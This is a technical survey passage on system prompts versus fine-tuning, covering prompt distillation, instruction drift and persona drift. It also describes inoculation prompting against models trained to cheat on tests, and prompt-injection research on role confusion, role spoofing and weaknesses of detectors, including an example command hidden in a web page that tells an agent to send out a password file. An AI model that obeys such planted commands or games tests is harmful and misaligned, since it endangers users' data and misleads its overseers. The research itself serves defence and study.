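The copy must never have *s* in its input. *Generative Prompt Internalization* (2024) points out that if the prompt stays in place during fine-tuning, the model learns to answer with it but later has to answer without it. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) applies the same principle to facts. The teacher's input includes each question and its correct answer, while the student's includes only the question.

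This loss compares only the outputs, so a distilled model could reach the same answers through different activations. The closest evidence is Skianis and Likas's rank-1 edit for step-by-step reasoning, but it did not come from distillation and replaced only one simple instruction. Researchers could test a distilled system prompt by feeding the same replies to the distilled and prompted models and measuring the relative error between their activation shifts, as Heyman and Vandeputte did for steering.

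### Keeping a trait out of the weights with a prompt

The mismatch that hinders distillation can also be useful. A model can learn something valuable and something harmful from the same training data. In inoculation prompting, developers take the training examples that show the harmful trait and add a system prompt that asks for it, then leave the prompt out when they deploy the model. The model learns to associate the trait with the prompt and shows the trait less when the prompt is absent. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) notes that Anthropic has used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6.

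In one test, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on programs that cheat by working only for the test shown in the problem. Without inoculation, the model cheated on 96.3% of new problems. With a version of inoculation that also adds clean examples, it cheated on 4.9%. But when a user typed the inoculation prompt, the rate rose to 75.6%, compared with 31.5% for the original model given the same request. The training had still taught the model to cheat, but mainly when given that prompt.

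Africa and Holmes therefore replaced the English prompt with a new token that users cannot type. They first trained the token to stand for the harmful trait, with the rest of the model frozen, then used it as the system prompt during fine-tuning and deleted it before deployment. The resulting model normally cheated on 4.4% of the problems. When a user typed the English request, it cheated on 29.7%, slightly below the original model's rate.

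The trait was still in the weights, because it returned when the deleted token was put back. In models trained on dangerous sports or financial advice, none of about 1,040 typed prompts brought the activations at the end of the system prompt close to the state that the token produced. This supports the explanation that the method ties the trait to an activation state that ordinary text can't produce. However, an automatic search with access to the weights found strings that partly restored the trait in two of the three models.

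Hiding the trait also doesn't help if the model still shows it without any prompt. A Qwen model trained to agree with users' wrong answers did so 29.8% of the time without inoculation and 27.4% with the deleted token. Africa and Holmes cite other researchers who attribute part of the method's success to training under any fixed prompt, whatever its meaning, and then testing without it.

The table compares a system prompt with fine-tuning on the properties that these experiments tested.

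| | System prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Works only while the prompt is in the input, as with the prompted specialists of Sourati and colleagues | Works without a prompt, although Africa and Holmes made a trained trait depend on one |
| Dependence on attention | Needs attention to the context; silencing a few heads greatly reduced its influence in the tests by Pandere and colleagues | Needs no instruction to attend to; Minder and colleagues found traces from the first tokens of random texts |
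| Reach across inputs | Affects the text that follows it, including passages unrelated to the prompt's subject, as Sourati and colleagues found | Varies: narrow training left traces on unrelated text, while instruction tuning changed the model studied by Wolfram and Schein mainly on instruction-like input |
| Reversibility | Complete once the prompt is gone, because the weights stay the same | Often possible, but the stitching method of Sharma and Trivedi needs the earlier model and works at different depths in different models |

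## A system prompt over a long conversation: why its influence fades

Unlike fine-tuned weights, a system prompt competes with every new message for attention. Users had often noticed chatbots straying from their instructions in long conversations. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this effect, which they call instruction drift, in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*.

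The researchers wrote 100 system prompts and used short programs to check whether replies followed them. For "Always reply in French", the program estimates the probability that a reply is in French. Other prompts set a character, prescribed an answer format or gave the model facts to remember. Two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, each with a different system prompt, then exchanged messages for eight rounds. To test the copy told to reply in French at a given round, the researchers replaced its partner's message with a fixed question, such as what it would do as a tourist in London, and scored the new answer from 0 to 1. They left these test answers out of the conversation.

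Across 200 conversations, adherence fell clearly within the eight rounds. GPT-3.5 followed its prompts better, but its score still dropped by 10%. The chatbots also gradually began to follow the instruction given to their partner. If the partner was told to be joyful, the French speaker could start to sound joyful too. It had never seen the partner's system prompt, so it could only have picked up the tone from the partner's messages.

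### How well current models keep to an instruction

Newer models still drift from their instructions over a long conversation. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) ran 50-turn conversations with eleven models, including Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-oss-120B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The instructions came from real users (e.g. "All responses must be snarky") and appeared in the user's messages instead of a system prompt. The table shows how much accuracy fell between the first turn and the last.

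| Instructions | Average of all models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One, at the start | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three, at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, two more later | 63% | 40% |

A reply counted as correct only if it satisfied every instruction in force. The 63% overstates the drift because a reply had to satisfy three instructions at turn 50 but only one at turn 1.

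Some models hardly drift. *IHBench* (2026) tested voice agents on structured tasks and found that success fell as conversations grew longer in 24 of 26 model configurations, all except GPT Realtime 1.5 and GPT Realtime 2. The decline was over three times as steep in open-weight models as in proprietary ones. At the average rates, a success rate of 70% would fall over 20 turns to about 45% in an open-weight model and 63% in a proprietary one. The study could not determine whether training data, model size or audio handling caused this gap.

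### Attention that falls in steps

Li and colleagues suspected that drift happens because the model attends less and less to the system prompt. For each token the model wrote, they measured the prompt's attention share, π, by adding up a head's attention weights on the prompt's tokens. They plotted π for one head in layer 24 of LLaMA2-7B over 12 conversations. It stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply before the next one, a pattern they call attention decay.

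If the head spread its attention evenly over all the text, the share would instead fall a little with every new token, whoever wrote it. Li and colleagues explain the steps geometrically. Adding the prompt's token vectors with positive weights gives a cone of directions. In a simplified transformer without MLPs or normalisation, they prove that the tokens the model writes stay close to this cone if every head maps vectors in the cone back into it. The user's tokens can point in other directions and widen the cone. On this account, the user's tokens draw attention away from the prompt, but the model's own tokens resemble the prompt too closely to do so.

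The theorem depends on a strong condition on the heads, and it concerns the directions of the vectors, not the attention weights. Li and colleagues also prove that randomly chosen user tokens eventually widen the cone to the whole space. In LLaMA2-70B, whose vectors have 8,192 dimensions, that takes more than 8,192 tokens, but the model's context window holds only 4,096. The measurement covers a single head of a smaller model than the one that drifted.

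To counter the decay, they proposed split-softmax, which raises the prompt's share from π to π<sup>k</sup>, where *k* is between 0 and 1:

new weight on a prompt token = old weight × π<sup>k</sup> / π

new weight on any other token = old weight × (1 − π<sup>k</sup>) / (1 − π)

With *k* = 0.5, split-softmax raises a share of 0.64 to 0.8 and a share of 0.04 to 0.2. InstABoost, which multiplies the instruction's weights by a constant before rescaling, would need a factor of 2.25 to match the first increase and 6 to match the second. Split-softmax therefore boosts the weights more the further the share has fallen.

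Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with repeating the system prompt before the user's messages and with a form of contrastive decoding. All three methods improved adherence to the system prompt but lowered MMLU scores somewhat. For the same drop in MMLU, split-softmax did at least as well overall as the other two. It was strongest in the early rounds, and repetition in the later ones. Contrastive decoding worked very well in the first round, but the benefit didn't last.

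The extra attention from split-softmax helps even at the start of a conversation, before any attention has decayed. This weakens the argument that attention decay causes drift, because the later benefit may not come from making up for lost attention.

### The arithmetic of dilution

The softmax function gives a simple reason to expect some decay. Suppose a system prompt has *P* tokens and the rest of the conversation has *t*. A head gives every prompt token a score that is higher by *b* than the score of every other token. The prompt's attention share is then

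share = *P*e<sup>b</sup> / (*P*e<sup>b</sup> + *t*)

The table shows the share for a prompt of 200 tokens.

| Score advantage *b* | *t* = 800 | *t* = 3,800 | *t* = 19,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 3 | 83% | 51% | 17% |
| 6.2 | 99% | 96% | 83% |

With an advantage of 3, the share falls from 83% to 17% even though the prompt's tokens score as highly as before. The share depends only on the ratio *P*e<sup>b</sup>/*t*, so *b* has to grow with the natural logarithm of *t* to keep the share constant. Here *b* would have to rise by ln(19,800/800), or 3.2. Ordinary attention has no term that makes this adjustment automatically.

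The advantage also depends on what the model is writing, because each new token has its own query. This matters for interpreting *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), in which seven models revised research proposals under repeated pressure to improve them. When asked for the original constraints, the models restated them almost perfectly, but their proposals stopped meeting those constraints. The paper presents this as evidence that the models had not forgotten the constraints.

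The result shows that the models could still read the constraints, but it doesn't rule out dilution. A direct question about the constraints might give the prompt an advantage of 10, and therefore a share of over 99% even at *t* = 19,800. A request for a more ambitious proposal might give it a much smaller advantage. In some cases, but not all, asking models to restate the constraints at intervals made them violate fewer of the constraints they could recall.

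### Two prompts followed by the same text

Attention and influence can differ, so a better test is to measure how much of the prompt remains in the activations. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) did this by giving a model two different prompts followed by the same text and subtracting the activations at each token *t* of that text. This difference is like the prompt-induced shift, but the baseline is a second prompt instead of no prompt. The main experiment used 400 pairs of prompts, some differing in one word and others being paraphrases, translations or unrelated sentences. Xiang ran each pair with eight Wikipedia passages and averaged the difference over them to isolate the part that depends only on the prompts.

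This part shrank roughly as a power of *t*:

size of the difference ∝ *t*<sup>−α</sup>

Beyond the first layers, the exponent α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and about 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained models with random weights. Ten times as much text reduces the difference to a quarter if α is 0.6, and to a half if α is 0.3. If attention were spread evenly, α would be 1 and the difference would fall to a tenth.

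The difference in activations between two prompts faded about as fast when the prompts were unrelated sentences as when they differed in one word. In the last layer of the smallest trained model, α was 0.70 for the unrelated sentences and 0.69 for those that differed in one word. A larger difference between prompts starts out larger in the activations, but does not last longer in relative terms.

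The exponents for trained models slightly overstate how much the prompt's influence fades, because averaging over passages cancels any difference whose direction varies with the passage, even if the model still responds to the prompt. Without this cancellation, α in the deeper layers of the smallest model was 0.52 to 0.57 instead of 0.58 to 0.67.

Training makes the prompt's influence fade faster. Xiang explains this by separating two routes. A token can attend to the prompt directly, or it can attend to an intermediate token that has already absorbed information from the prompt. Xiang calls the indirect route relay. In the untrained model, relay hardly faded, and it supplied 73% to 97% of the difference that remained late in the text for every layer measured after the first. Early in training, between about 0.3 and 1 billion tokens, relay began to weaken and the prompt's influence faded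 faster.

By the end of training, relay still supplied about half of the late difference. But the direct and relayed parts now partly cancelled each other, so neither part alone predicted the rate of forgetting any longer. The prompt's share of attention did not predict it either, because much of that attention went to tokens, such as the first, that carry little information about the prompt.

Forgetting the prompts may also be the right response to these texts, since the Wikipedia passages were unrelated to them. When Xiang shuffled the passages' sentences, the deeper layers of the trained models mostly forgot more slowly, perhaps because incoherent text gave them less worth attending to. A system prompt stays relevant throughout a conversation, and instruction tuning might teach a model to retain it, but the models with measured exponents had only been pretrained.

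### A bound that applies only to enormous texts

Xiang also proved that the difference must eventually vanish. For a model with *L* layers and a constant *C* that depends on its weights,

size of the difference ≤ *C* × *P*(*L* + ln *t*)<sup>L−1</sup> / *t*

The proof starts from dilution. Let Δ be the gap between the highest and lowest scores a head gives at any one position. A prompt token's advantage cannot exceed Δ, so the prompt's share of attention is at most *P*e<sup>Δ</sup>/*t*. Relay can slow the decline, but each further layer adds at most one factor of about ln *t*. For very long texts, the difference therefore shrinks almost as fast as 1/*t*. The proof requires the scores to stay within fixed limits, so it does not cover designs that scale them up as the context grows.

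A limit on the share is informative only if it is below 1, which requires *t* to exceed *P*e<sup>Δ</sup>. In the first three layers after the input layer of the smallest trained model, the typical gap was 17 to 18. With a gap that large and a prompt of 30 tokens, the text would have to be over 700 million tokens long for the limit to be informative. Xiang's measurements stop at about 2,000 tokens, so the theorem doesn't explain the measured exponents, and an exponent below 1 doesn't contradict it.

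The bound is more relevant to untrained models, whose attention is nearly uniform. A simplified model with uniform attention and one adjustable number per layer closely reproduced the curves of an untrained Pythia model. Dilution and relay are therefore enough to explain forgetting in that case, but Xiang has no such model for trained networks.

### Adding back the lost attention

If dilution causes the forgetting, cancelling it should stop the forgetting. Xiang added a boost to the scores of the prompt's tokens that grows with the position *q* of the current token:

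boost = *s* × ln((*q* + 1) / *P*)

With *s* = 1, this gives the logarithmic growth that the dilution formula requires. In the last layer of the smallest trained model, α fell from 0.65 to 0.25. As a control, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long stretch of text just after the prompt, and α fell only to 0.53. The effect therefore came mainly from attention to the prompt rather than from disturbing the model.

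The full boost raised perplexity on the Wikipedia passages by 16.1%. A half-strength boost raised it by 2.6% and lowered α to 0.48. A boost fitted separately to each head stopped the forgetting entirely but raised perplexity by at least 140%.

Xiang concludes that the forgetting requires dilution. The experiment clearly shows that enough extra attention preserves the prompt's influence, but it is weaker evidence about the cause, because extra attention might do the same if something else had weakened that influence.

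In a behavioural test, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had to answer in French over eight turns while an English-speaking user kept asking for the next chapter of a story. Xiang compared the logarithmic boost with a constant boost of the same average strength.

| Boost | French in the last three turns | Conversations entirely in French |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% to 87% (all turns after the first) | 25 of 32 |
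| Logarithmic, *s* = 0.1 | 90% | 27 of 32 |
| Constant, same average | 94% | 27 of 32 |
| Logarithmic, *s* = 0.25 | 96% | 29 of 32 |
| Constant, same average | 94% | 28 of 32 |

Both kinds of boost seemed to help, but the differences are too small to establish with 32 conversations. The logarithmic boost had no clear advantage over the constant one. Xiang infers that extra attention matters and the shape of the boost does not, but the test could hardly have detected an effect of shape because the two boosts were nearly the same throughout at these strengths. When a conversation becomes ten times longer, the stronger logarithmic boost grows by 0.25 × ln 10, or about 0.6, whereas cancelling dilution would take an increase of 2.3.

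Boosting also made the model talk about its instruction. When Xiang forced the same model to write one very long answer, boosting raised the share of answers whose second half discussed the instruction from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of this was filler after the story had ended. In the eight-turn conversations, the extra echoing came mainly in the first reply, and the constant boost caused more of it there.

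### Replies that carry the instruction forward

Dilution alone does not fit the steps that Li and colleagues found, and it fits another result from *SEQUOR* even less. In some conversations, the user replaced the instruction every ten turns, and average accuracy returned to its first-turn level each time, even at turn 41. If the score advantage were fixed, an instruction that arrived after 40 turns of other text would start out weak.

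Accuracy then often fell faster than it had after the first instruction. The formula predicts a slower fall, because ten more turns add only a quarter to the competing text after 40 turns but increase it greatly near the start of a conversation. Canaverde and colleagues did not look inside the models, so the cause is uncertain. Attention heads may attend more to recent tokens, which would help a new instruction at first. The model's earlier replies may also matter, since by turn 42 it has written about 40 replies that followed other instructions.

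Other experiments confirm that a model imitates the replies already in its context. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) found that spoken-dialogue models followed early instructions at least as well in longer conversations as in shorter ones. The earlier assistant turns came from a checked script that obeyed the instructions, so longer conversations contained more examples of compliance. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) had one model take over a conversation from another. Weaker models could follow the accumulated instructions better when a stronger model had written the earlier replies.

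Xiang's experiments show the same effect for language. When models wrote their own continuations, a classifier could still tell from a short stretch of text 512 tokens later which language the prompt was in, with 81% accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m (guessing would give 50%). It could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. But when prompts in different languages preceded the same text, the language difference in the activations faded about as fast as a one-word change. The prompt sets the language of the first words, and the model then continues in that language.

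This record can fail too. In each of the three scenes tested, between 4 and 11 of the Qwen model's 32 continuations switched language, mostly to Chinese. After a switch, the mistake is part of the text the model continues from, so the model can imitate it.

A rule that shows in every reply, such as answering in French, should therefore last longer than one that rarely applies, such as never mentioning prices. Each reply in French adds an example of the rule to the conversation, whereas replies on unrelated subjects don't show that prices are forbidden. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of rule directly.

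Imitation could also explain why drift affects methods that do not depend on attention to a prompt. *DIAL* (2026) trains a steering method that intervenes at every token, so a growing context can't dilute it as it dilutes a prompt. The method kept more of the requested concept than a prompt that gave the instruction only once. Its effect still weakened over ten turns, and its overall score was 0.75 in the last turn. A version trained on long contexts scored between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout. When the user restated the instruction in every turn, combining prompting with steering worked best.

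### Conversations that pull a model out of character

A model can also drift from its default character, the helpful assistant, when it has no system prompt. *The Assistant Axis* studied this by looking for the direction that separates this character from others the model can play. The researchers used system prompts to make three open models play 275 roles, such as a ghost, a bard or a consultant. They computed the direction much like a persona vector, by subtracting the average activation for the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant. A larger component along this Assistant Axis means the model is closer to its default character.

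Other AI models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns with the model under test, which had no system prompt. The model stayed close to the assistant end of the axis during coding and writing tasks, but moved far from that end when users described emotional problems or pressed it about its own consciousness.

The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, so length was not the main reason for the drift. The message predicted only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model can also recover. In one conversation, a user told Qwen3-32B to play a broker who helps with insider trading, and it gave unethical advice. After several ordinary questions about investing, its activations returned to the assistant's normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in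 half of the attempts.

Distance from the assistant end made harmful answers more likely (correlation 0.39 to 0.52), although it depended on the role. An angel and a demon were about equally far away, but the demon gave more harmful answers. To limit the drift, the researchers proposed activation capping, which sets a minimum τ for the component along the axis *v*:

*h*(new) = *h* + max(0, τ − *h* · *v*) × *v*

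If τ is 5, the method adds 3*v* when the component is 2 and nothing when it is 7. The formula is a special case of Heyman and Vandeputte's prompt steering replacement, with *w* = −*v*, *b* = τ and *z* = *v*. Capping therefore pushes each token by a different amount too, but the researchers set the threshold from typical activations instead of training it. They chose the 25th percentile of the component over a large set of replies, which was close to the assistant's average.

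The researchers applied the cap at 8 of 64 layers in Qwen3-32B and 16 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. On jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a harmful persona, harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers used these same tests to choose the best of many settings, so the trade-off may be slightly worse on new ones. They also replayed conversations in which the models had encouraged delusions or suicidal thoughts. With capping, the models gave more cautious answers and suggested that the user seek contact with other people.

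Capping protects the model's default character, but a developer may write a system prompt to give it a different one, such as a theatrical storyteller. The cap may then counteract the prompt.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of content and length more directly in *ContextEcho*. They copied the context at several points in real coding sessions, some with over a thousand user turns. They asked each copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded the copy. As a control, they replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure. A judge model rated from 0 to 3 how closely each answer matched the usual assistant manner. After filler, a model might reply that it has no preferences, but after a real session it might choose Python.

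In 17 of 23 models, the real session lowered the score by at least 0.3 relative to filler. The shift usually appeared by the first measurement and did not grow afterwards. Compaction, which condenses the earlier conversation to save space, made almost no difference on average. In a later test of newer models, Claude Opus 5 shifted most (1.20), GPT-6 hardly shifted, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between.

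The size of the effect is uncertain because judge models from different companies gave conflicting results, sometimes even on its direction. Simple counts of hedging phrases and expressions of preference did confirm that the models' manner changed. All 23 models in the comparison continued a session written by Claude, so some of the change may be imitation of Claude's style. A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual manner in nearly all the models. But on new formatting tasks, an unrelated exchange with the same structure worked just as well, so Ding and colleagues describe the reminder as a general reset.

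*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) suggests that sycophancy may add to such shifts, because training rewards models for replies that fit the user's expectations. When the user is another model, each can adapt to the other. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation settled into a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping call these end points attractors, a term for states that a changing system tends to settle into.

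They located each style by converting the replies into vectors with a separate text-embedding model, so their results describe the text and not the debaters' activations. Let *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> be the end points of models A and B when each debates itself, and *m* the end point of A when it debates B. Then

pull on A = (*m* − *s*<sub>A</sub>) · (*s*<sub>B</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub>) / ‖*s*<sub>B</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub>‖²

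A pull of 0 means A moved no closer to its partner's style, and a pull of 1 means it moved the whole way along the line between them. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.27. Claude Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so too. On average, two different models ended 23.6% closer together than their separate end points were, though much of their movement was in directions other than toward each other.

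Each debater's system prompt told it to support or oppose a proposal and gave reasons. Ko and Geiping asked the models for their own position after every turn. The Gemini, GPT and Qwen models moved towards neutral whichever side they were assigned, and GPT models told to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it. Grok 4.1 stayed strongly in support throughout. The debates had the same number of turns, so the length of the conversation can't alone explain these differences, which must also depend on the models and their partners.

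## Instructions hidden in a web page: how the model mistakes who is speaking

A system prompt loses influence gradually over a long conversation, but one piece of hostile text can override the model's instructions at once. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to summarise a web page. The agent fetches the page with a tool, but an attacker has hidden a command in it to find a file of passwords and send it to an outside server. Such a command is a prompt injection, meaning text in a low-authority channel that gets the model to treat it as an instruction. The page arrives under the tool marker, so the agent should summarise the page and ignore the command.

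An agent that ignores a command hidden in a web page may have recognised the page as data, or it may only have matched the command to attacks from its training. Ye and colleagues stress this difference because an agent that relies on resemblance could obey the same command if it were reworded. Researchers have looked at agents' attention and activations to tell the two cases apart.

### Attention that moves to the planted command

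*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) measured how strongly the last token of the input attends to the original instruction, just before the model starts its answer. When the data contained a planted command, this attention dropped sharply in some heads and moved to the command instead. The paper calls this the distraction effect, and it was stronger for the kinds of attack that succeeded more often.

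To build a detector, they first had to find the heads that show the effect. They gave the model 30 random sentences with an instruction to say a certain word, then the same sentences with a simple counter-instruction added. For each head, they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the instruction's attention share in both conditions:

head score = (μ<sub>clean</sub> − 4σ<sub>clean</sub>) − (μ<sub>attack</sub> + 4σ<sub>attack</sub>)

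Only heads with a positive score qualify. Suppose a head's share averages 0.60 on clean inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and 0.20 on attacked inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Subtracting four standard deviations from the clean average gives 0.48, and adding four to the attacked average gives 0.36. The score is the difference, 0.12, so the head qualifies. If both standard deviations were 0.06, the score would be −0.08 and the head would not qualify. In Llama-3-8B, only about 0.3% of the heads qualified, or roughly three of 1,024.

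The detector averages the instruction's share of attention over these heads and raises an alarm when the average is low. Hung and colleagues measure its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On five models and two datasets, the detector scored between 0.97 and 1.00. In Llama-3-8B, using every head instead of the selected few lowered the score on one dataset from 0.986 to 0.821. Longer data reduced attention to the instruction only slightly, so the added text of an attack does not by itself explain the drop in attention.

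Hung and colleagues did not test whether changing the model's attention would make it resist the hidden command. A model must attend to a command to obey it, so the shift in attention may accompany the failure without causing it. The same uncertainty applies to the focal heads found in conflicts between system prompt and user.

A study of automatic grading also shows that attention is a poor guide to how well a defence works. In *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) studied how language models grade student answers that include a request for a high score. They added three defensive instructions to the prompt of Qwen3-4B and averaged the model's attention over all layers and heads.

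| Defensive instruction | Position | Attention to the defence | Drop in attention to the planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the student's answer as data | Before the answer | 0.073 | 54.5% |
| Check the answer for hostile content | After the answer | 0.071 | About 28% |
| A final constraint on the grading | After the answer | 0.090 | About 32% |

The defence that drew the most attention away from the request did not itself receive the most attention. Li and colleagues think the first instruction worked best because it told the model how to treat the answer before the model read it. The attention mask supports this explanation, because a warning after the answer can't change the activations at the answer's tokens. But the three instructions also differ in wording, and this part of the study measured attention in one model, not the marks it gave.

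### A probe for who is speaking

Ye and colleagues propose a different account, called role confusion, in which the model obeys the planted command because it represents the command as the user's text. To measure this, they used their linear probes for roles. For each model, they took 250 passages of web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and made one version of each passage for each role (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool). Reasoning is the text that some models write for themselves before they answer. They added filler where necessary so that a passage's position in the input did not reveal its role.

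The probe takes the activation at one token and gives a probability for each of the five roles. Ye and colleagues trained it only on the tokens of the passages, not on the markers, so it had to learn how a marker changes the activations of the text that follows.

They then applied the probe to an ordinary conversation in which a user asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes. They ran it with the correct markers, with no markers, and with everything inside a single user message. The table shows the average probability that the probe in the middle layer gave to each text's original role.

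| Original role of the text | Correct markers | No markers | All under user markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

When the model's former reasoning carried user markers, the probe gave it only a 2% probability of being user text. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "marked as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in largely the same way, and that style outweighs the markers when they conflict.

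To imitate an agent reading a web page, researchers put messages from 200 real conversations under tool markers. In four open models, the probes still gave users' text a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output. In gpt-oss-20b, replacing the correct markers with tool markers lowered the probability of user text from 99.7% to 87.6%.

These results show what the probe detects, which may not be everything the model represents. Style never conflicted with the markers in the probe's training data, so the probe could fit that data without separating the two. The model could also store information about the markers in another direction that the probe doesn't use.

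### Confusion and obedience in 1,000 trials

The agent trials test whether the probe's measurements are related to the model's behaviour. Ye and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b summarise a web page 1,000 times. They kept the planted command the same but varied the text around it in 212 ways, some of which made a claim about where the command came from. They measured the probability of user text only over the command's own tokens.

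The agent obeyed in 2% of trials in the group with the lowest probability of user text and 70% in the group with the highest. Framings that attributed the command to the user tended to produce the most confusion, but they might also have been more persuasive for some other reason. Ye and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression that controlled for the claimed role, and the probe's measurement still predicted success, with a coefficient of 6.01. Raising the probability of user text by 10 percentage points multiplies the odds of success by *e*<sup>0.601</sup>, or about 1.8, which would turn a 20% chance into 31%.

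They also designed an attack that exploits role confusion, and its success rose with the measured confusion in much the same way.

This is good evidence that the probe measures something relevant, since the probe makes its prediction before the agent writes anything. But the result doesn't prove that the confusion causes the obedience. To show that, researchers would have to change the activations along the probe's direction without changing the text, and check whether the agent still obeys.

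### Why a late system prompt may not count as one

The same probes gave an unexpected result for system prompts. Ye and colleagues took conversations without markers, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, with its correct markers, at token 100. The probe assigned the prompt only about a 5% probability of being system text, while unmarked text at the start of the input got close to 100%. Even when the system prompt was in its normal place, the probability fell quickly at later token positions.

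This suggests a reason besides fading attention why the later parts of a long system prompt can lose priority. The model normally receives its system message first, so it may have learned to rely on position instead of the marker. Ye and colleagues tested only one model here and warn that system prompt training varies a lot between models.

They also returned to the conflicts from *Control Illusion*, in which the user contradicts the system prompt. On 160 of these prompts, they used the ratio of the system and user probabilities to predict whether the model would follow the user's instruction. The AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.59 when they used the number of tokens instead. Mistaken roles may therefore contribute to these failures too, but the ratio leaves much of the outcome unexplained.

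### Style is only one of the cues

In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with planted text that imitates both the style and the layout of a user's message. Some models refuse a harmful request whoever makes it, so the researchers also had the real user make each request. Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7% of the planted requests and 28.6% of the same requests from the user. The figures were 47.8% and 49.8% for GPT-5.4, and 22.0% and 34.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 gave the imitation about as much authority as the real user. The test let the attacker insert any text into the tool's output, but real tools may filter some of it.

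To separate the two cues, the researchers asked models whether the message containing a certain snippet was a tool result. In one version, only the style was misleading. In the other, the messages were random web text, so only the layout could mislead. Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely erred on misleading style but failed on false layout, while GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with style. The finding that style dominates therefore doesn't hold for every model.

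The model could reliably identify who is speaking by looking back to the latest special token that opens a message and reading the role next to it, because only the application can insert those tokens. Edelman and colleagues show that even a two-layer transformer can do this lookup. But in ordinary training data, the style, layout and special tokens all indicate the same role, so a model can learn to use any of them and do equally well.

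Researchers demonstrated this confusion about who is speaking in a small two-layer transformer trained on artificial conversations. After the equivalent of instruction tuning, the model inferred roles from the content of nearby tokens. The researchers then trained it to resist misleading content. Its attention moved to the most recent role word, but it did not check whether a real special token came before that word, so fake role markers now misled it.

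Qwen3.5-27B behaved similarly. Training it against misleading content worked well on new examples of the same kind, but raised its accuracy on a few of the false layouts to only 36.2%. Training it against false layouts did not improve its accuracy on misleading content. Passing a test for one kind of imitation is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the reliable rule.

### What the detectors measure

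A developer who can read a model's activations might try to catch an injection before the model acts on it. Several signals could serve as the alarm, but a signal that an attack is present need not indicate that the attack is working. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five signals in two open models. Two were the attention shift found by Hung and colleagues and a version of the role probe. The others were:

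- PIShield, a probe trained to distinguish prompts with injections from clean ones.
- An exposure probe, trained to detect whether an agent has just read an injection.
- The Jacobian lens, which converts activations into words the model might later write, here combined with a classifier that looks for words such as "injection" and "fake".

Each model's test set contained 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts in the same template, so a detector could not succeed by recognising the format alone. Each detector gets one AUROC score for separating attacks the model obeyed from the harmless texts, and another for separating attacks it did not obey from the same texts.

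| Detector | Qwen3.6, successful | Qwen3.6, unsuccessful | Gemma 4, successful | Gemma 4, unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention shift | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

The attention shift, exposure probe and role probe were better at detecting attacks that worked, while PIShield and the Jacobian lens were better at detecting attacks that failed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that the model can easily recognise a blatant injection and therefore reject it, whereas a subtler one may influence the answer without the model recognising it as strongly. If so, a detector trained only to find injections could miss many of the attacks that work.

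The role probe's results fit Ye and colleagues' theory but don't test it directly. Gupta and Tembey measured how much the planted text resembled system text, while Ye and colleagues measured how much it resembled user text. The successful and unsuccessful attacks also differ in wording and type. Some successful attacks were rewritten versions of failed ones, including 234 of the 569 for Gemma. A detector could respond to these differences instead of to the attack's influence.

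*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) identifies a similar weakness in the usual test of these probes, which compares the moment an agent reads an injection with other moments in the same conversation. A simple classifier that used only position and text length, with no data from the model itself, scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on this test.

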